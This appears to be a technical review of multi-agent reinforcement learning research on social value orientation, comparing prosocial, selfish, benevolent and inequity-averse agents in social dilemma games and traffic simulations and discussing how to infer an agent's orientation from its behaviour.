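For each game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together, one each at social value orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and repeated this with three random seeds. Each agent spent about half its episodes with copies of itself and half with the others. For comparison, they also trained groups of four agents, each on its own reward alone.

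The selfish agents in a group all carried similar mixtures of resources. The SVO agents carried different mixtures, and those with higher angles leaned more toward cooperation. (One sentence in the paper gives the ratio of red to green the other way round, but it goes on to call the behaviour more altruistic, so this is probably a slip.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Madhushani and colleagues report, the SVO agents learned only unconditional strategies. Each agent either cooperated or defected, whatever its partner did. The payoffs suggest why. Against a cooperator, cooperating costs an agent 2 points (3 instead of 5) and gives the partner 3 more. Under the weighted sum this is worth doing if 3 sin θ exceeds 2 cos θ, which happens above 34°. Against a defector it costs 1 point and gives the partner 4, which is worth doing above 14°. The same arithmetic for all three games gives these thresholds:

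| Game | Cooperate with a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 34° | above 14° |
| Chicken | above 63° | above −22° |
| Stag Hunt | above −27° | at no angle below 90° |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents at −15° and 0° do better by defecting against anyone, and agents at 60° and 75° do better by cooperating with anyone. The best choice depends on the partner only at angles between 14° and 34°, and none of the four agents was in that range. This calculation treats each meeting separately. Because an episode contains several meetings, an agent might still gain from rewarding or punishing its partner, but these agents apparently didn't learn to do so.

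An agent that always cooperates doesn't need to track what its partner does or gets. It can collect green resources and fire the beam just as well without telling one partner from another. The 75° agent has the most prosocial reward of the four, but its policy may contain nothing about its partner's outcomes. Predicting those outcomes would still help the critic, which doesn't choose actions, because they make up most of the reward.

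The evidence that the strategies were unconditional is somewhat indirect, because the measurements of the SVO agents are average inventories over 500 interactions. These averages show how much an agent cooperated but not with whom. A plot of each agent's choices against each partner's would show directly whether the choices depended on the partner's.

The thresholds suggest that Stag Hunt and Chicken are better games for finding agents that track their partners. In Stag Hunt, all four agents do best by matching their partner. The 0° agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate, while 11% is enough for the 75° agent. In Chicken, the agents at −15°, 0° and 60° should do the opposite of what their partner does, and only the 75° agent should always cooperate. If researchers probed these agents for their partner's next action, they might well find more information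 about it in the selfish ones.

### Prosocial mushrooms

The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players, and Madhushani and colleagues added a fifth agent at 90°. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it. A green one gives 0.4 to everyone, and a blue one gives 0.75 to everyone except the eater. Under the weighted sum, the mushrooms are worth this much to an agent that eats them:

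| Mushroom | −15° | 0° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.97 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Green | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Blue | −0.19 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The agents' diets broadly followed these values. Those with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, and those with low or negative angles ate red ones. The low-angle agents even ate some orange mushrooms, which cost the eater 0.1 and can destroy red mushrooms that someone else might have eaten. (The table leaves out digestion, which freezes a player for 10 steps after a green mushroom and 15 after a blue one.)

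Madhushani and colleagues conclude that the method works with more than two players, and the result supports that. But it gives little reason to think that the 75° agent represents its co-players' outcomes. The agent is rewarded as soon as it eats a blue mushroom, just as it is for a red one, so it can learn that blue mushrooms are good in the same way that a selfish agent learns that red ones are. The two agents could differ only in which colour they prefer.

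An experimenter could separate the two explanations by freezing training and letting the agent find blue mushrooms when no co-player is there to benefit. An agent that favors blue mushrooms themselves would keep eating them, but so might an agent that had learned who benefits, because its trained behavior could carry over to a situation it never met in training.

### Selfish agents that learned to respond

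Madhushani and colleagues then froze the SVO agents and trained a new, purely selfish agent to do well against them. They trained another against the frozen selfish groups. If varied partners make an agent adaptable, the one trained against SVO agents should do better with agents it has not encountered before.

In Stag Hunt, the selfish agent trained with SVO partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The one trained with selfish partners always defected, because those partners had always defected. In Chicken, the agent trained with SVO partners learned to do the opposite of its partner, while the one trained with selfish partners mixed cooperation and defection regardless of its partner.

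The method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every new agent learned to defect against everyone. A selfish agent does best to defect against both a partner who always cooperates and one who always defects, so it had nothing to gain from telling them apart. Some of the strangers in the tests played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move. Constant defection earns roughly 1 point per meeting against such a partner, while cooperation would earn about 3.

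The test scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best, averaged over scenarios:

| Game | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

SVO partners helped slightly in Stag Hunt and hardly at all in Externality Mushrooms, and they hurt in the other two games. When Madhushani and colleagues added earlier, less skilled versions of the partners to the training, selfish partners gave the better score in all four games. Even the advantage in Stag Hunt may be noise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both kinds of agent always defected, yet their scores differed by 0.04, twice the gap in Stag Hunt. Madhushani and colleagues call that difference surprising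 and don't explain it.

The agents that adapted to their partners in Stag Hunt and Chicken gave no weight to others' rewards. They had to work out what kind of partner they were facing because their own payoff depended on it. Finding information about a co-player in an agent's hidden state with a probe is therefore poor evidence that the agent is prosocial.

### One reward, two roles

Identical agents with a 90° target split into givers and takers, partly because the target requires each agent to earn less than the group's average, which they can't all do. The weighted sum has no such requirement, but agents trained on it also split into givers and takers.

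Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup on the average of their two rewards. For two players, this is the 45° weighted sum scaled down by a constant. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode, and as a free rider otherwise. All ten pairs ended up with one cleaner and one free rider, as did all ten pairs in a harder version of the game, in which cleaning failed half the time.

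At 45°, an agent gets the same reward for an apple whoever eats it, so it has no reason to avoid a complete division of labour. Selfish pairs also ended up with one cleaner and one free rider in every run, although they cleaned less and collected fewer apples. Here too, a free rider's behaviour is weak evidence of the reward it trained on.

Wei and colleagues got both agents to clean by adding a preference for fairness. Their reward for two players is

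(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and smaller values of ρ penalise inequality. They set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, and applied the formula to the players' future returns rather than to single steps. If one agent gets nothing and the other gets 10, the first agent values this outcome at 1.7, whereas it values 5 each at 5. A plain sum with the same α would give 7 and 5, so the agent would prefer the unequal outcome. With the inequality penalty, both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs of the harder version and six out of ten of the normal one. An agent with this reward needs to know how its co-player is doing relative to itself, because the value of the next apple depends on who is behind, which it doesn't under the plain weighted sum.

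### Agents that receive their orientation as an input

Each SVO agent described so far has a fixed angle, which affects its network only through the reward. Comparing a selfish agent with a prosocial one therefore means comparing two networks, whose hidden states may differ for many reasons, including their random initial weights. If a single network received its orientation as an input, a researcher could change the orientation while keeping the weights and the scene the same.

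*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) trains each agent on a weighted sum of all players' rewards, including its own. A matrix sets the weights, rather than an angle. At the start of each episode, the program sorts the agents into random groups. Within each group, it draws weights between 0 and 1 and scales them so that each agent's weights add up to 1. Rewards of players in other groups get no weight.

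Each agent sees the matrix with random noise added, and the amount of noise varies between agents. An agent may therefore know fairly well how much it values its partner but not whether its partner values it. Baker expected this to make agents watch what others do.

He first tried it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player lost 2. Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile in a single round if an agent values its partner's reward at least half as much as its own. With two players, half the episodes have no sharing, and in the other half about three quarters of the random draws pass this threshold. An agent therefore meets a partner with good reason to cooperate in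 about three of every eight episodes.

After training the agents, Baker tested them with reward sharing switched off and told them it was off. They still cooperated with each other. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they were reciprocating. Agents trained only on their own rewards ended up always defecting.

Both the noise and the differences in what agents knew mattered. When both agents saw the same noisy matrix, they ended up always defecting. When they had the same level of noise but saw different random values, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. In Cleanup and Harvest, though, Baker found the noise unimportant, since agents that knew their randomly drawn preferences exactly did well enough.

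A three-player version tested whether agents remember what others have done. In each round, two agents played while the third watched. In one test, an agent only watched until the last round, when it played against a program that always cooperated or always defected. It usually defected more against the defector. This needn't involve much memory, because agents observe the actions from the previous round. In a harder test, an agent played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, watched that partner play a constant defector, and then played each of them. It cooperated more with its old partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but was far from perfect at telling the two apart.

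The harder test gives some reason to expect that the hidden state records co-players' conduct, since the agent could not store it anywhere else. Baker didn't probe for such a record. It would also track what co-players had done rather than how well they were doing, and the agents showed this behaviour when their reward was entirely selfish.

With these agents, one could replay the same episode with different matrices and test whether the hidden state encodes more information about the co-players' rewards as the weight on those rewards rises. The experimenter would have to control for the matrix itself, because a probe could read it almost directly from the input. The critic would be poorly suited to this test, because Baker gave it the true matrix and all the information the other agents received about that matrix.

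In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues also gave policies an input related to orientation. Their agents learn how much reward to share with others, and each policy receives a role derived from the resulting orientations. The agents arrived at a stable division of labour. Language models can be given their angle in words. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), players assigned low angles asked for more resources than they offered in trades, and did so far more often than prosocial players.

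### Orientation in simulated traffic

Driving is a mixed-motive game as well, since every driver wants to get through first and nobody wants a crash. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained simulated vehicles on a weighted sum of their own reward and the average reward of vehicles within 10 metres. In their formula, this average includes the vehicle itself, so its own reward counts a little even at 90°, where all the weight is on the average.

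In a preliminary experiment on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues gave each vehicle a random angle between 0° and 90° in every episode and included it as an extra input to the policy. They then gave all the vehicles the same angle and compared success rates (the share of vehicles that reached their destination) across angles. The rate was highest at an intermediate angle.

The full method instead learns the mean and spread of the angles during training, adjusting them so that traffic as a whole does better. All vehicles share one policy network, which no longer receives the angle. The angles affect only what this shared policy learns, so two vehicles with different angles will act the same way in the same situation. This method therefore can't produce selfish and prosocial drivers to compare.

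| Training reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 70.8% | 60.5% | 82.9% | 72.4% | 61.1% |
| Neighbourhood reward only | 65.7% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 71.6% | 6.3% |
| Weighted sum, learned angles | 73.7% | 79.0% | 86.1% | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Average reward of all vehicles | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned angles helped most at the intersection, where vehicles often have to give way. Training on everyone's average reward failed completely, because a single vehicle affects the average too little to learn which of its actions helped. Wei and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem, in which rewards that have little to do with an agent's own actions add noise and slow its learning.

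Peng and colleagues use separate networks to predict a vehicle's own future reward and its neighbourhood's, then weight the results by the cosine and sine of the angle and add them. This works because the reward is a weighted sum. The neighbourhood network is a rare example of a network trained specifically to predict others' rewards, using only what one vehicle can see. But it is part of the critic and separate from the policy, so it doesn't show that the policy contains any such prediction.

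More recent work also uses fixed weights but applies them to different things. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) trains vehicles with separate weights on their own travel time, their group's, the other group's and everyone's. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses sine and cosine weights in a mathematical model of congestion, without learning. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) finds that agents in Harvest and Cleanup consistently change how they gather resources when their assigned preferences change.

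*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios, objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including themselves. This is true when the weights are the angle's cosine and sine, because their squares always add up to 1, so a low weight on others means a high weight on oneself.

The other objection is that the formula counts all of another driver's reward, including the reward for progress toward a destination nobody else can see. Agents in Cleanup have a similar difficulty, since an agent's reward can include apples that co-players eat outside its view.

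## Agents that judge others' outcomes by their own reward model

The SVO agents discussed so far learn from their co-players' actual rewards, which the simulator supplies. Outside a simulator, an agent usually can't read any reward but its own. Mohamed and colleagues therefore trained agents that receive their co-players' observations and actions but not their rewards. Each agent judges how the others are doing from its own experience. If it has earned 1 point for each apple it ate, it counts an apple as worth 1 point to a co-player too.

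The idea goes back at least to *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), which trained a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat. Either could harm the other by colliding with it. To estimate the value of the cat's situation, the program swapped the robot and the cat in the robot's view of the room and applied the robot's own value estimates to the result. Robots that gave this estimate more weight harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive, partly because a harmed cat leaves the room and is no longer a danger.

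### From its own apples to everyone else's

During training, each agent of Mohamed and colleagues receives every player's transitions. A transition consists of what a player observed, what it did and what it observed next. The agent uses its own transitions and rewards to train a reward model, which is a network that predicts its own reward:

predicted reward = f(observation, action, next observation)

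The agent then feeds a co-player's transition into the same network to estimate what it would have earned in the co-player's place. This estimate matches the co-player's actual reward if the game rewards all players for the same events and the transition shows the rewarded event. Centring each observation on its own player also helps, because an apple in front of a co-player then looks the same as an apple in front of the agent. In Clean Up, the correlation between estimated and true rewards was 0.98 to 0.99.

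An agent that only cleans would soon have no recent examples of eating to train its reward model on. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded transitions and keeps training the model on them.

The agent next keeps a running total for each player. This is the same fading sum that Hughes and colleagues used, with estimates in place of the co-players' rewards. Such a total only looks back. If a co-player has been cleaning for a while, its total is near zero, even though apples are about to grow for it. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their fairness formula to future returns, but they used the other players' actual returns. Mohamed and colleagues offer an optional "look-ahead" instead. The agent runs its own critic on the co-player's next observation and adds the result to the total:

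assessment = running total + w × γ × critic's value of the next observation

The weight w is (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ), where γ is the discount factor and γλ is the fraction of the old total that remains after each step. This weight puts past and future rewards on the same scale. Suppose γ is 0.99, γλ is 0.96 and a player steadily earns 0.1 points per step. Its running total settles at 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, and an accurate critic estimates its discounted future reward as 0.1/0.01 = 10. Since w is 0.25, the weighted estimate is also about 2.5.

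### Three ways to care

The assessments then go into one of three social terms. Below, *own* is the agent's assessment of itself and *others* is the mean of its assessments of its co-players.

- Benevolence: α × others
- SVO: α × (cos φ × own + sin φ × others)
- Inequity aversion: −α × (average amount by which co-players are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

For the two averages in the last formula, a co-player that isn't ahead (or behind) counts as zero.

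Adding the SVO term differs from using the plain weighted sum because the agent's own reward also counts outside the term. With α = 1 and φ = 45°, an agent in a one-step episode gives its own reward a weight of 1.71 and the others' a weight of 0.71, which is equivalent to an assigned orientation of 22.5° under the plain weighted sum.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999 to explain why people turn down unfair offers and punish free riders. Hughes and colleagues applied it to games with many steps, loosely calling the dislike of being behind "envy" and the dislike of being ahead "guilt". They found that guilt helped in Cleanup, where an agent can shrink its penalty for being ahead most quickly by cleaning, which grows apples for others. Envy helped in Harvest, where a single envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining players that took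 too many, though the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion helped largely by giving agents an early signal of their actions' long-run effects. But Hughes and colleagues also built a small game in which an agent could press a button to send its apples to another player. Guilty agents pressed the button even though they could only lose apples by doing so, and selfish agents never did.

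### In the reward or in the policy update

Mohamed and colleagues tried the social term in two places. In the simpler version, they add it to the agent's reward, as in the earlier work, so the critic learns to predict the agent's own future reward plus the future social term.

The other option leaves the reward and the critic's objective alone and changes only the policy update. Besides checking its own results against its critic's prediction, the agent calculates how much better than predicted things went for each co-player, judged by its own reward model and critic:

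cross score = estimated reward + γ × critic's value of the co-player's next observation − critic's value of its current one

If a co-player eats an apple and the critic values the co-player's position at 10 both before and after, the score is 1 + 9.9 − 10 = 0.9. The agent combines this step's score with later ones, which count less. A benevolent agent then adds α times the co-players' average score to its own. If the co-players do better than expected after the agent cleans, the agent becomes more likely to clean. If they would have done equally well whatever the agent did, their scores cancel out on average and don't change its behaviour.

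The Escape Room game shows how much the choice matters for the critic. On each step, each of five agents can wait, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it on the same step, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10 points. The highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two stand at the door.

If a benevolent agent with α = 1 pulls the lever in an episode that the group solves on the first step, it gets −1 and its co-players get 10, 10, −1 and −1, which average 4.5. With benevolence in the reward, the agent's training reward is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so its critic is trained on the co-players' rewards as well as its own and learns to predict 3.5. With benevolence in the policy update, the agent still pulls the lever, but its critic is trained only on its own reward and learns to predict −1.

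Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, also changed only the policy update and trained the critic in the ordinary way. In their two-player games, an agent estimates how good a pair of actions is for itself, then adds its estimate for the same pair with the roles swapped. Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate fully in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, an ordinary selfish learner easily exploited such an agent, averaging 3.7 points per round while the agent averaged 0.7. When the agent could retaliate after defections, the selfish learner came to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points.

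Applying the preference in the policy update doesn't always mean that the critics learn only from the agent's own reward. Peng and colleagues also apply their SVO angle in the policy update, but one of their critics learns from the neighbours' rewards.

### What the groups earned

Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in Escape Room, five in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest. Every agent could see the whole map. The table gives the group's total return per episode and, for the last two games, the lowest individual return. The numbers are averages over eight training runs.

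| Preference | Others' outcomes | Escape Room | Clean Up | Lowest | Harvest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence | true, in reward | 17.0 | 1530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence | estimated, in reward | 0 | 1512 | 0 | −1604 | −522 |
| Benevolence | estimated, in update | 15.7 | 1286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| SVO | true, in reward | 14.9 | 1405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
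| SVO | estimated, in reward | 0 | 1357 | 0 | 280 | 4 |
| SVO | estimated, in update | 4.7 | 1205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion | true, in reward | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | estimated, in reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | estimated, in update | 0 | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |

(The large negative totals in Harvest come from agents firing penalty beams at each other, and they vary enormously between runs.)

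Agents can learn to cooperate without receiving anyone else's reward. In each game, at least one kind of agent that estimated others' rewards did much better than agents with no social preference. In Harvest, benevolent agents that used the estimate in the policy update earned about twice as much as selfish ones and ate their apples four times as late on average, so more of the patches survived. Agents that received others' true rewards still produced more in Harvest.

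Whether the estimate works better in the reward or in the policy update depends on the preference. Inequity aversion works in the reward because an agent that gets ahead loses reward, so it learns to hold back. If the same preference is in the policy update, getting ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to its co-players' scores, and the agent is not penalized for staying ahead.

Benevolence mostly works better in the policy update than in the reward. When Mohamed and colleagues put it in the reward for Escape Room, without the look-ahead, no agent ever opened the door. The reward models therefore had no examples of the 10 points for leaving and could not predict a good outcome for any other agent.

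SVO has a further limit in the policy update, which gives the agent's own score a weight of 1 + α cos φ and the others' average score a weight of α sin φ. With the values chosen for Escape Room (α = 5 and φ = 60°), the others count about 1.2 times as much as the agent itself. The benevolent agents used α = 3, so the others counted three times as much as the agent itself. This difference may be why the benevolent agents earned 15.7 and the SVO agents only 4.7.

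In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents earned 1353 with estimated rewards and 964 with true rewards, but this advantage probably comes from look-ahead, which only the agents with estimates had. Look-ahead roughly doubled their return, so without it they would have earned less than the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think look-ahead keeps agents from mistaking a cleaning co-player for one that is badly off, but they haven't tested this directly. The formula also gives a look-ahead to a player that is eating, so the gap between the two players shrinks only if the critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position.

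The fairer division under benevolence and SVO has a similar explanation, since the lowest earner in Clean Up got nothing when the same estimates went into the reward. Agents with true rewards also always had the preference in the reward, so their unequal returns are weak evidence about the value of true rewards themselves.

### Who does the unpaid work

In Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most but shared it least evenly. The two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning, while the highest earner ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. When the policy update used the estimate, the two lowest earners ate more but still did 89% of the cleaning. Only the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead shared the work fairly evenly. Each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40%.

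The extra apples in Harvest also went mostly to one agent. Under benevolence with true rewards, a single agent collected about 560 of the group's 657. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with φ = 0, which only rescales an agent's own reward. These agents earned 302 in total, and their lowest earner got 31, more than the lowest earner in any row of the table. A more equal outcome therefore isn't necessarily evidence of a social preference.

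In Escape Room, someone has to lose a point pulling a lever so that the others can leave. Without an added mechanism, the same three agents took the loss in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger in which each agent tracks its own average return across episodes and estimates everyone else's. An agent that has been ahead gets less credit for new gains. With this ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever-pulling in all eight runs, and even the lowest earner gained 1.27 points per episode.

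But the group's total fell to 13.1 because the agents didn't coordinate their turns. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull 18% of the time, which matches the rate Mohamed and colleagues observed. Giving the policy an input for how far ahead or behind the agent had been made little difference, since the agents still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

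### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues also limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window. During training, an agent still received each co-player's view, but that view might show a part of the map that the agent had never seen from the co-player's position.

Benevolence in the policy update still worked when agents could see only part of the map. In Clean Up, these agents earned about 1,280, as they had with the full map, and 1,725 when they had a memory. In Harvest, where training ran longer than in the full-view runs, they earned 646 without memory, compared with 187 for selfish agents.

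In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents without memory earned nothing with the look-ahead and 111 without it. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, so they weren't the cause. Agents given true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, but 573 without it. The critic had apparently learned too little about what a co-player's window implied for that player's future, and the agents responded to gaps between players that didn't exist.

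During training, none of these agents can see a co-player's reward, but they all need its exact observations, which people don't get from one another.

### When an apple is worth more to someone else

An agent that uses its own reward model to estimate a co-player's outcome is correct only if both players value things equally. Suppose two agents eat 10 apples each, and an apple is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second. Their true outcomes are 10 and 20. The first agent counts 10 for both and the second counts 20 for both, so each calculates that the outcomes are equal and gets no inequity penalty.

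Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents. The lowest earner still did better with estimates than with true rewards:

| Preference | True rewards | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (estimate in update) | 1 | 101 |
| SVO (estimate in update) | 16 | 121 |
| Inequity aversion (estimate in reward, with look-ahead) | 117 | 224 |

But the test couldn't show whether misjudging others does any harm, because no group divided the apples according to what they were worth to each player. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest in every kind of group, even when the agents had access to true rewards.

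Using other agents' true rewards can also cause problems when agents receive different rewards for the same outcome. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave five Harvest agents 0.5 points per apple and another five 1.5 points. With the target-angle reward, the low-reward agents tended to aim their beams at the high-reward ones, since this narrowed the gap in rewards. They reduced the problem by measuring each agent's running total against its own highest and lowest so far. Agents that judge others by their own reward model might avoid the problem by accident, because a low-reward agent would count everyone's apples at 0.5.

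Apples were rewarding for every agent in these tests. A benevolent agent that misjudges the size of a co-player's reward will still have an incentive to help. In the asymmetric games of Morri and colleagues, agents learned to cooperate even though the players' payoffs differed in size, but the payoffs had the same order from best to worst. If apples harmed some co-players, a self-referenced benevolent agent would presumably keep growing apples for them. *EMOTE* (2023), a related method, tries to handle such differences by translating the other agent's situation before evaluating it. In one example, one agent wants green pellets and the other wants red ones. The method swaps the colours before applying the first agent's value estimates, so a red pellet counts for the other agent as a green one would for the first.

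### What remains when training ends

The agent uses the reward model, the running totals and the cross scores only during training. Afterwards, its policy acts on the agent's own observation alone. The agent has learned to estimate what it would have gained in a co-player's place, but its policy may not contain that estimate. Mohamed and colleagues reported returns, behaviour and the accuracy of the estimates, but did not analyse the hidden state.

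Their design would make a simple comparison of hidden states hard to interpret. The policy and the critic both read from one shared network. The policy update carries information about the co-players' outcomes into that network even when the critic's objective is selfish, so selfish rewards may not be the only ones that shape the hidden state. The full-view observations also show every player's position, so a probe might find a lot of information about the co-players even in a selfish agent's hidden state.

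The agents with memory and a 15 × 15 window would be better subjects. Their policy and critic have separate memory units, so a researcher could probe each one for what happens to co-players outside the window. Tracking those co-players would directly help the critic predict reward when benevolence is part of the reward, but when benevolence is in the policy update, it would help only so far as they affect the agent's own apples.

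## Estimating an agent's orientation from its behaviour

In the experiments so far, the designers knew each agent's orientation because they had written it into the training reward. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to estimate its orientation from that behaviour. Comparing the networks of prosocial and selfish agents requires knowing which agents are which, but agents with very different orientations can behave identically.

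### Take or share

Suppose an agent can "take", which gives it 3 points and its co-player nothing, or "share", which gives each of them 2. Under the weighted sum, taking is worth 3 cos θ and sharing is worth 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ, so sharing is better when tan θ exceeds 0.5, or θ exceeds 26.6°. An agent at 30° and an agent at 90° will therefore both share every time, although the first values its co-player's points slightly more than half as much as its own and the second places no value on its own points. The observed reward angle is 45° for both, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

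Testing the agent with other payoffs would narrow the range. If sharing gave the co-player only 1 point, the threshold would be 45°, and at half a point it would be 63°. An agent that shares in the first game and takes in the second must have an orientation between 45° and 63°. The slider measure uses the same principle, but an observer of Cleanup can't choose the payoffs.

Inconsistent choices can help too. Suppose the agent sometimes picks the worse option, but does so less often when the difference in value is large. A common model is

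probability of sharing = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

where β measures how consistent the agent is. Sharing beats taking by 0.13 at 30° and by 2 at 90°. With β = 1, the 30° agent shares 53% of the time and the 90° agent 88%, so the observer can now tell them apart. But a 30° agent with β = 15 would also share 88% of the time. The observer has to know how consistent the agent is before the percentages mean anything.

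A selfish agent may also share if it expects retaliation. Suppose both players make this choice in every round, and the co-player shares until the agent takes, then takes for the rest of the game. Mutual sharing earns the agent 4 points a round, 2 from each player's choice. Taking earns it 5 points once and 3 in every round after that. By sharing, the agent gives up 1 point now to keep 1 extra point in each later round, so sharing earns more on average if every round has a more than 50% chance of being followed by another.

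The last round of a game can show whether an agent shares even when it will get nothing back. Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, used a trust game with five turns. On each turn, an investor receives 10 coins and passes some of them to a trustee, who gets three times that number and returns as many as they like. On the fifth turn, the trustee gains nothing by returning coins, and most of the trained agents learned to keep nearly everything. Agents with a prosocial reward did this less often than selfish ones, by 34 percentage points for one type of agent and 22 for another. Among 198 people who played the game, those who said they had tried to score well for both players were 16 percentage points less likely to keep nearly everything on the last turn than those who had played for themselves.

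The agents' rewards suggest that generosity on the last turn depended on a dislike of inequality, which a single orientation angle leaves out. Prosocial agents valued the other player's coins at no more than half their own, so altruism alone could never make them give up a coin. But they also disliked inequality, and each coin that a richer trustee returns narrows the gap between the players by two. Some agents may also have kept returning coins because they never learned to stop.

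### Reading drivers' angles from their trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning methods search for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to estimate the SVO of human drivers from recordings of 92 merges on a Los Angeles highway.

Schwarting and colleagues first learned from the recordings what drivers want for themselves. They then modelled each merge as a game in which every driver maximises a weighted sum of their own reward and the other driver's. For each candidate angle, the model predicts a trajectory, and the closer that trajectory is to the one the driver took, the more likely the angle. They used the resulting estimates to predict where the cars would go next. The table gives the squared error in position relative to the simplest model.

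| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Drivers treat other cars as obstacles that stay in lane | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best single angle for each driver in a merge | 0.821 |
| Game with angles re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline improvement of 25% is relative to the first row. The game between selfish drivers is the fairer baseline for testing whether SVO matters. Compared with that baseline, adding one number per driver still cut the error by about 20%, which is a substantial gain.

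The angle estimated from a driver's behaviour may not measure an orientation. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked selfish after two seconds, more prosocial at five seconds, when dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car was in. People's scores on the SVO Slider Measure keep much of their rank order over four years, so an angle that changes twice within one merge probably reflects something else. It may only describe whether the driver is yielding at that moment, and a driver can yield out of fear of a collision.

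Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). This difference could come entirely from the situation, since a merging driver is running out of lane and the same person might let someone else in a few minutes later.

In a simulation where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were getting in each other's way. Before and after that, it was uncertain and drifted away from the true value, because a driver with nobody nearby acts the same at any angle. *SocialTraj* (2025), a later method that estimates SVO for the same purpose, assumes each vehicle plans optimally, so a driver's mistakes can also affect the estimated angle.

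People's behaviour may not fit a fixed angle in simpler games either. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They fitted a model in which a player can switch between a cooperative and a defecting intention, each with its own reward function. About 21% of the players switched frequently. Averaging such a player's choices would give an intermediate orientation that might not describe the player at any point in the game.

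### Helping others or enjoying the work

The driving study could estimate angles because it had a model of what drivers want for themselves. Without one, there is another ambiguity. An agent that cleans the river may care about its co-players' apples, or it may just like cleaning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when an observer can separate the two. In their model, an agent's total reward is

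own reward + λ × co-players' mean own reward

The altruism level λ equals tan θ in the weighted sum, so λ = 1 corresponds to 45°.

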